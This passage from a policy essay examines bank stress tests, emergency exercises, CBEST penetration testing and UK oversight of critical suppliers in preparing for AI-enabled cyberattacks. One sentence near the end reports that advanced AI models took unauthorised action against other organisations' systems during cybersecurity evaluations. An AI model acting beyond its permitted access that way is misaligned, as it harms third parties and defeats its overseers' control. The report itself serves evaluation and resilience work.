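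In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about 75% of the companies' business. They found that the regulator had used loans made between 1979 and 1997 to estimate how often borrowers default, and never updated the estimates. In the older data, people who had borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who had borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. During the crisis, defaults were four to five times what the model predicted.

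The scenario was also too mild. House prices fell 11% from their peak in the test and about 18% in reality. Worse, prices in the test rose slightly for the first two and a half years, when new loans are especially likely to default. The test also covered only loans the companies already held. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so earlier tests had left out many of the loans that later caused them to fail.

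In the illustration above, one pass in the easy exercise raised the chance of being ready from 40% to 46%. Twenty-four passes would raise it above 99% if each were independent evidence. But the regulator used the same model, with the same errors, every quarter. If a company passed once because the model underestimated defaults, it was likely to pass the next time for the same reason. A long record of passes in the same test may therefore be only slightly better evidence of readiness than a single pass.

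Frame and colleagues calculate that an updated model with extra information, such as borrowers' credit scores, would have shown a shortage of capital by late 2007. If it had also used the actual fall in house prices, it would have shown the shortage almost two years before the rescue, but nobody in 2006 knew how far prices would fall. The companies would have passed even the improved test until shortly before the crash, because it still left out future loans.

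The tests may not have been the main reason outsiders relaxed. Many investors already expected the government to back both companies. The regulator had also long been short of money and authority, and the companies spent heavily on lobbying. Still, the repeated passes gave nobody a reason to demand more capital.

The European bank tests of 2010 give clearer evidence that results changed outsiders' behaviour. Regulators published the results in July, when investors worried that some governments might not repay their debts. The price of insurance against European banks defaulting fell by 20 basis points (0.2 percentage points) in the following week, according to Euromoney's *Europe's latest bank stress test fails to impress*. A banker quoted in the article recalled that investors had been sceptical at first but reacted positively. There was little other news at the time, so the tests probably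 contributed to the fall, although the initial panic had also died down.

Only seven of more than 90 banks failed Europe's 2010 stress tests. Prosser complained in *The stress tests that meant nothing* that Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed easily, yet the Irish government had to prepare to rescue them a few months later. The scenario left out a government default, the possibility that most worried investors. Banks had to mark down the government bonds they held for trading but not the much larger amounts they held elsewhere, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011). National supervisors also used different definitions of the capital that counted towards the pass mark.

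According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, supervisors usually keep test results for individual banks secret, which lets them try severe scenarios without alarming anyone. When they plan to publish results to calm markets, they generally choose a less extreme scenario. Tests meant to reassure therefore deserve less trust, because an unready bank is more likely to pass them.

Regulators made the 2011 test tougher. They assumed a deeper recession, higher borrowing costs for banks and possible losses on all the banks' government bonds, and they adopted a stricter definition of capital. Eight banks failed and another 16 only narrowly passed. But even this test missed serious trouble at Dexia, a Franco-Belgian lender that passed in July and needed a government rescue in October.

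### How one scenario can make firms alike

A published test can also weaken the system it measures. Suppose a health authority announces that it will test hospitals against criminals who use AI to write convincing emails that steal passwords. Every hospital buys the email filter that scores best against this attack, and some cut spending on backups to afford it. They all pass, but the next attack arrives through a supplier's software update, which the filter does not check, and every hospital struggles to restore its records.

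Sharing a defence is risky even against the attack it was designed for. If hospitals use the same filter, an attack that gets past it at one hospital will get past it at all of them. As with the ten banks that shared a cloud provider, this danger would not be visible in any one hospital's results.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, fears that something similar will happen to American banks. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its stress test models and scenarios and invite comments on them. Barr's dissent, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), predicted that the changes would bring "illusory comfort". He argued that banks would buy risky assets that the published models treated as safe, and temporarily protect themselves against losses in ways they could not sustain in a real crisis. If many banks copied the Fed's way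 of measuring risk, a "model monoculture" could develop. They might all accumulate the same assets, and would then all be hit if the price of those assets fell. The test would be unlikely to show the full damage, because it leaves out how trouble spreads when several large banks are under stress at once.

Barr also warned that the test could become easier without banks becoming safer. He said three of the revised models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, worth roughly $115 billion. The Fed said in its proposal that changes to another model would largely offset this effect, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

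The Fed finalised the changes in September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Supporters had a reasonable case. The results help determine how much capital banks must hold, and another governor, Waller (2025), argued in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that disclosure would make the process fairer and lead to better models. Outsiders need to see a model to find its errors. The final rules also test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks a year and count the one that causes the larger loss (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*). This makes it somewhat harder to prepare for a single scenario.

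The experience of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac supports Barr more than Waller. Their regulator published every equation and number in its model, so anyone could have checked whether the estimates were out of date. But publication did not lead to corrections, and it made the model cumbersome to change. Frame and colleagues conclude that the test became a "compliance exercise" that gave the companies less reason to invest in managing their own risks. However, the Fed plans to invite comments every year, and it supervises many banks rather than two politically powerful companies.

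Barr's prediction that banks will grow alike rests on argument rather than data. *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, an article in the trade press, raises the same concern about predictable tests and notes that earlier reforms had already reduced most banks' responsibility for producing their own estimates. It would take several years of data on what banks own to show whether they are converging, and even then they might be buying the same assets for reasons unrelated to the tests.

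Firms could converge in their use of AI too. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that existing stress tests examine economic scenarios but not whether firms' AI models would fail together, and proposes measuring how similar those models are. The proposal rests on a theoretical model of markets, but the danger is easy to imagine. If the Bank of England's 2027 test shows that one AI security product performs well in the frontier AI scenario, many firms may buy it, and an attacker who learns to evade it could breach them all.

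### Exercises that lower confidence

Some exercises make people less confident. *In-Situ Simulation Enhances Emergency Preparedness in Pediatric Care Practices* (Kalidindi, Kirk and Griffith, 2018) describes visits to 20 children's clinics in Florida, where staff used a manikin to practise for emergencies such as a seizure or a cardiac arrest. Doctors' average rating of their clinic's preparedness fell from 3.89 to 2.89 out of five. The researchers suggest that the doctors had been overconfident until they saw communication break down or discovered that nobody had a clear role.

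Support staff in the same clinics became more confident instead, and their rating rose from 2.95 to 4.02. The two groups were judging the same clinics but were no closer to agreement after the exercise. The doctors started about one point more confident than the staff and ended about one point less confident. The staff may have gained most from learning basic tasks, while the doctors may have noticed how much could go wrong. Without a separate measure of how the clinics performed, nobody can tell which group was more accurate. The paper also gives no statistical test of the decline in the doctors' rating.

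All the participants found the exercise effective, so the doctors' lower rating did not mean it had failed. English hospitals showed the same healthy doubt after their 2015 Ebola exercise, which left them worried about treating several patients at once.

### When confidence helps

Too little confidence can be dangerous as well. A sound bank can fail if its depositors and lenders panic, so a test that convinces them it is safe can help prevent its failure. Barr (2025) writes in *Statement on Stress Test Proposal* that the first American stress test, in 2009, restored confidence in the banks, enabled them to raise capital and got them lending again.

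Barr supports stress tests and defends how the Fed has run them, but Frame and colleagues also note that the 2009 test was widely seen as credible. It covered 19 large banks and, Euromoney reports, required ten of them to raise another $75 billion. Banks that could not raise the money from investors could get it from the Treasury. The test therefore identified weak banks and came with the means to strengthen them, whereas the 2010 European test passed two Irish banks that soon needed rescuing.

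Confidence may help people in an emergency for a different reason. A duty director who doubts her own authority may wait for a colleague's approval while an attack spreads to ten more hospitals. In Manchester, one interviewee thought the confidence staff gained from Exercise Socrates had helped persuade them to use a plan that was still a draft. But the studies of confidence described above did not test whether more confident people act sooner or make better decisions in a real event.

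The benefit also depends on what people are confident about. After several exercises, the duty director can reasonably be confident that she has the power to disconnect a hospital and knows whom to call. She has much less reason to be confident that disconnecting it will stop an AI-enabled attack, because the facilitator decided what happened after she gave the order. If she confuses knowing how to disconnect the hospital with knowing that it will work, she may act quickly but take too long to notice that the attack is still spreading.

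## What better design can fix and what needs other measures

Better design can make an exercise harder for an unready institution to pass, but it won't provide engineers or a second records network. In a real attack, the ministry might need those more than another rehearsal.

### Designing an exercise that can fail

Advice on designing exercises is easier to find than proof that it works. Chambers and colleagues drew ten themes from their 15 studies, including how to write scenarios, choose players and train facilitators. The evidence in those studies is limited, so the case for most design choices rests on reasoning and on exercises that went wrong without them.

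One remedy for false confidence is to have players write down predictions before they start, which takes perhaps 15 minutes. The duty director could list ten things she expects to happen, for instance that she will give the order to disconnect within an hour, and say how sure she is of each. Suppose she gives all ten a 90% chance and only six happen. If 90% had been right and the events were independent, six or fewer would happen in only about one exercise in 80, so she was probably overconfident. Events in an exercise are seldom independent, because one late decision delays the rest, so the ministry should look for the same pattern over several exercises. Nobody seems to have tested whether writing predictions makes players more realistic the next time.

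If organisers decide after an exercise what counted as success, they can nearly always find some. They can avoid this by setting the pass criteria in advance, as FEMA does with its targets. But players then concentrate on whatever the organisers measure, and officials who fear failing in public may set easy targets. Somebody must also keep the standard up to date, which the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed to do.

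A pass also doesn't show how close the players came to failing. The organisers could keep closing hospitals beyond the sixth until the response breaks down. If ambulances have nowhere to go once nine hospitals close, the minister can compare that number with the size of a likely attack. England's 2015 Ebola exercise revealed a limit in a similar way. Such an exercise takes longer and always ends in failure, so it suits an institution that wants to find its limits but not one that wants to reassure the public.

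Participants who know the date of an exercise can reread the plan the night before. The Swiss pharmacy that failed to form a crisis team in its first exercise would probably have managed it with a month to prepare. But an unannounced exercise in a hospital takes staff away from patients, and somebody must be able to call it off if a real emergency begins. Phoning all forty hospitals on a Sunday night would provide some of the same information with little disruption.

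Surprise also affects who takes part. If the ministry always invites its most experienced duty director, it learns nothing about how the deputy who covers weekends would perform. But some decisions belong to ministers, who need notice to attend. Officials played the ministers in RAND's European exercises, so the results are a better guide to what advice a cabinet would lack than to what it would decide. It is hard to persuade real ministers to give up an afternoon, and those who come may say little for fear of looking ignorant.

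Evaluators from outside the institution have less reason to be lenient. They may also be harder to impress than the players, as the instructors on the children's trauma course were. The ministry could borrow evaluators from another country's health service. However, they would need time to learn how English hospitals work, and they would see weaknesses that the ministry might prefer to keep secret.

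Repeating one scenario trains people well but makes them look readier for other scenarios than they are. But if the organisers change everything each year, they can't tell whether the ministry has improved. They could keep one task the same, such as redirecting patients, and change the cause of the disruption from a cyberattack to a faulty update of a shared AI model.

The pandemic exercises and Winchester Accord showed that institutions need to track corrective actions and retest the changes. The main drawback is that each retest takes time that could go to a new scenario. Publishing the findings lets outsiders press for action, but it can also help attackers and make players less frank. Financial supervisors often compromise by publishing combined findings from many firms without naming any. That protects weak firms from criminals, and also from losing customers who might have moved their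 money.

### Attacking and restoring real systems

The ministry's scenario included a help desk that reset a password for a caller who sounded like the head of IT. In a tabletop exercise, the manager of a real help desk could reply that her staff always check who is calling. In a live technical test, someone calls the help desk and asks for a new password, which shows whether the staff do check.

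British financial regulators have run tests of this kind under CBEST since 2014, and regulators elsewhere have adopted similar ones. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* sets out four phases:

1. **Initiation.** The regulator usually asks a firm to take part, although a firm can volunteer. It picks the services to test, such as payments, whose failure could harm customers or the financial system. The firm appoints a small control group of senior people, who identify the systems behind those services and hire two accredited companies.
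2. **Threat intelligence.** One company works out which attackers could plausibly target the firm and what they could learn about it, and writes scenarios from this.
3. **Penetration testing.** The other company carries out the scenarios. Only the control group knows about the test, so the firm's security staff respond as they would to real intruders.
4. **Closure.** The firm completes a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the regulator supervises the work.

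The testers attack the live systems that customers use, unless there are legal or ethical obstacles. The control group can halt the testers if they might disrupt a service. A full test usually takes nine to 12 months, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*.

Because the firm hires the testers, they have a motive to please it. CBEST therefore requires testers to tell the regulator if they suspect that the firm has left out a vulnerable system, warned its security staff or pressed for a favourable report. The regulators also encourage firms to use a different testing company each time.

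The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* covers 13 tests. Testers exploited unpatched computers and weak passwords, found passwords in spreadsheets, and reached help desks that did little or nothing to verify callers. The regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. Skilled testers with months to work will nearly always find something, so the count is a poor measure of how safe the firms are, but it is worrying that such basic methods worked.

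The same firms had rated their own ability to gather and use intelligence about attackers, and on average they exceeded their targets in every category. Those ratings may have been fair, because understanding attackers is a different skill from keeping them out, but a board that saw only the ratings would not have known about the spreadsheets.

Testing has not eliminated the basic weaknesses. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023) had already stressed them, and noted that it was doing so again. The 2025 findings name no firms, so outsiders can't tell whether the same firms failed twice or firms awaiting their first test had ignored the published lessons. Even so, testing has taught British regulators more about these weaknesses than discussion could have. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts the British approach with an American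 focus on tabletop exercises.

Other tests assume that an attacker has succeeded. ECB (2024) describes a stress test in which every preventive measure had failed and an attack had badly damaged the databases behind each bank's main systems. The European Central Bank had 109 banks answer a questionnaire and submit documents. It also made 28 of them carry out an actual recovery of their systems and prove that the recovery had worked, and supervisors visited them. For the other 81, supervisors had only the questionnaire answers and documents.

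The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. It told banks to work on their backups, their ability to keep services running after an attack, and their scrutiny of outside suppliers. It named no banks and gave few details, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB's cyber security test shows room for improvement for banks* (2024), so the public cannot tell which of the 28 banks recovered well.

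A hospital could run a similar test in a weekend. Its engineers would start a clock and rebuild the patient records from the latest backup on computers cut off from the network. Doctors would then look up 50 patients and check their allergies and prescriptions against a separate list. The clock should stop when the doctors can safely use the records, which may be many hours after the engineers finish copying files.

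The hospital would also need to know how much recent information it had lost. If it backed up its files at 2.00 each morning and criminals locked them at 7.40, staff would have to re-enter five hours and 40 minutes of notes. If the criminals had been inside the network for three weeks, the engineers might not trust any backup from that period, and far more would be missing.

The result would improve the ministry's next tabletop exercise. If the restoration took 31 hours, the facilitator could use that figure instead of inventing one, and the players would have to plan for a second night of working on paper. Using measured figures is good protection against untested assumptions like the oil planners'.

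Technical tests leave out a lot. A CBEST test attacks one firm at a time, but criminals with AI could try the same attack on hundreds. A hospital that restores its records in 31 hours in a test may take much longer if 39 others need the same engineers. These tests also don't show whether a minister would approve a shutdown in the week before an election, or whether customers of a healthy bank would withdraw their savings after hearing that another bank was offline. A tabletop exercise with the real minister might give some idea of the political decision, but players cannot show how a frightened public would behave.

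### The dispute over "wait and see"

Even a demanding test leaves an institution dependent on the same suppliers, which may not be accountable to anyone in its country. In 2026, British politicians and central bankers argued over whether the authorities were doing enough about this.

In a report on AI in financial services published on 20 January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, accused the financial authorities of a "wait and see" approach. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026), the committee objected that the Bank of England and the FCA ran no stress tests specific to AI. It also objected that the Treasury had not designated any AI or cloud company as a critical third party, the status that lets regulators oversee a supplier directly. The committee wanted the regulators to start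 such tests, and the Treasury to designate the major suppliers by the end of the year.

*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) rejected the criticism on the Bank's behalf. The Bank was analysing how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and markets. It was also simulating, with foreign partners, the conditions in which AI trading agents might herd, and was working to add AI to its cyber and operational tests. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had published two scenarios of attackers using new AI technology, so that firms could test themselves. Breeden also cited evidence that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, although that risk could grow quickly.

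CNA reports that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, gave the Bank some credit but said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury". Lucy Rigby, a Treasury minister, told the committee that the first designations should come in 2026 but declined to say which companies the government was considering.

Both sides had a point. Simulating how trading agents behave may help the Bank decide what rules to write, but it does not oblige a cloud company to answer a regulator's questions. The rules for critical third parties had been in force since January 2025, and more than a year later they still applied to no company. The Bank could not designate companies itself, because that power belongs to the Treasury, whose officials were still gathering evidence. But the Bank's Financial Policy Committee could have formally recommended that the Treasury move faster, as the MPs suggested.

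Regulators have since begun to oversee Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, starting on 13 July (Bank of England, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by HM Treasury*, 2026). In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). The Bank of England has also included frontier AI in its 2027 stress test.

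The committee has therefore got much of what it asked for, with two gaps. The first is that OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the nine. Google and Microsoft supply AI models too, but the oversight covers only particular services to finance. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed the first designations and said the government might need to add specific AI firms later. The second gap is that the stress test will cover operational disruption, whereas the committee had asked for tests to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks.

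The episode gives the substitution view little support. The Bank's simulations and the Treasury's designations went ahead in the same year, and Hillier kept pressing the Treasury after the Bank had listed its exercises. Nobody can know whether the Treasury would have acted sooner if the Bank had run fewer simulations. Exercises seem more likely to displace other protection inside a single organisation, where both draw on the same staff and budget.

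In cybersecurity, testing is still expanding faster than regulation. Business Quarter reports that in November the regulators began consulting on cybersecurity guidance that explains how existing requirements apply but adds no new ones.

### What other protection offers

Testing and stronger defences can work together, as they did with bank capital. In *Operational resilience in a rapidly changing world*, Oakes recalls that British banks rebuilt their capital after the 2008 financial crisis and the authorities then tested it every year. Oakes thinks this helped the banking system withstand the Covid-19 pandemic and the effects of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Government support for firms and households also protected the banks during the pandemic, so capital was only part of the reason they withstood it. Still, capital has an advantage over any scenario because it absorbs losses whatever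 their cause.

Spare capacity costs money in quiet years, so there is always pressure to reduce it. In November 2026 the Bank of England kept one capital buffer at 2%. But to let large banks lend more, it also announced reforms that will lower their requirements for Tier 1 capital, which absorbs losses first, by about half a percentage point in normal times. The Bank warned that deeper cuts would leave the system less able to absorb shocks, according to Sözcü's *İngiltere Merkez Bankası'ndan piyasalara uyarı geldi* (2026).

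Before Covid-19, Britain's health service had much less spare capacity. Hallett found that health and social care services were running close to or beyond capacity in normal times, even though many people in the UK and abroad thought in 2019 that the country was among the best prepared for a pandemic. The pandemic exercises had done little to add capacity.

Substitute suppliers protect against a different weakness, the single points of failure that many organisations share. *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports European supervisors' warning that AI-enabled attackers could exploit them. Form3, a payments company, runs its services on several cloud providers at once so that they can keep running if one provider fails. This is expensive, and it works only if the remaining providers have enough capacity for everyone who needs them.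 An exercise can test a substitute by switching off the main supplier, but someone must already have paid for the substitute.

Independent evaluation can reveal a dangerous ability before criminals get hold of a model. In July 2026, Andrew Bailey called for stronger international coordination on testing frontier models before wider release, according to Investment International's *Bank of England governor rebuffs cybersecurity aspersions but calls for international alignment*. Evaluation can also give ministers a view of the risk that is independent of the developer, which the players in RAND's European exercises lacked. But it protects nobody unless someone can delay the model or warn likely victims, and it may miss a model whose developer refuses to cooperate. Evaluation also carries risks. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that advanced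 models took unauthorised action against other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute.

Legal powers are cheaper than spare hospitals or duplicate networks. Under the UK's critical third parties regime, regulators can demand information from a supplier, assess its resilience and enforce rules, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). The EU had designated 19 suppliers under its own version by July 2026. But these powers do not provide a bank with an alternative when its cloud provider fails, and financial firms remain responsible for the suppliers they choose.

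In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge institutional reform. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast its effects arrive will depend more on human and organisational change than on those improvements. If they are right, institutions may have time to adapt.

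Spare beds, paper records and second suppliers fit this argument well, because they help against many kinds of attack. But there is a reasonable case against relying on them. Every hospital and bank needs its own, whereas evaluating a handful of models could protect them all, and recovery measures help little if a shock does most of its damage in minutes. A defence can also be neglected without being the best use of the next pound. Governments probably need both these backups and model evaluations, and exercises can help them decide how much to spend on each.

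### Finding out what is missing

Suppose the ministry replays its simulated attack several times, and each time the organisers give the players something they do not have. In the original version, the duty director disconnects all forty hospitals and the records company reconnects three a day. The table counts a hospital that gets its records back on the fifth day as five hospital-days without records.

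| What the organisers add | Day the last hospital reconnects | Hospital-days without records |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 287 |
| Clear legal power to give the order an hour sooner | 14 | 287 |
| Twice as many engineers | 7 | 154 |
| A reliable list showing that only 12 hospitals are exposed | 4 | 30 |
| The list and the extra engineers | 2 | 18 |

The legal power might keep the attack from reaching more hospitals, but it would not shorten the queue for reconnection. Doubling the number of engineers nearly halves the harm. The list cuts it by about 90%, because 28 hospitals never go offline. Without the replay, the ministry might have drafted its protocol, the easiest of the changes, and considered the problem solved.

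These numbers depend on the company's claim that it can reconnect three hospitals a day, which the ministry should check with a timed test. They also depend on the list being right. If the list wrongly clears one hospital, the attack could continue from there, and the duty director would have been safer disconnecting every hospital.

In an exercise, the organisers can hand the players a list in a few seconds. To have one in a real attack, the ministry must survey forty hospitals, make each of them report every change to its software, and employ somebody to check the reports. The finance ministry would also have to pay the extra engineers every year, although on most days they would have no hospitals to reconnect. As Hallett points out, elected politicians decide how much to spend on preparing for an event that may never happen, and they are tempted to put off that spending when they face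 more immediate problems.
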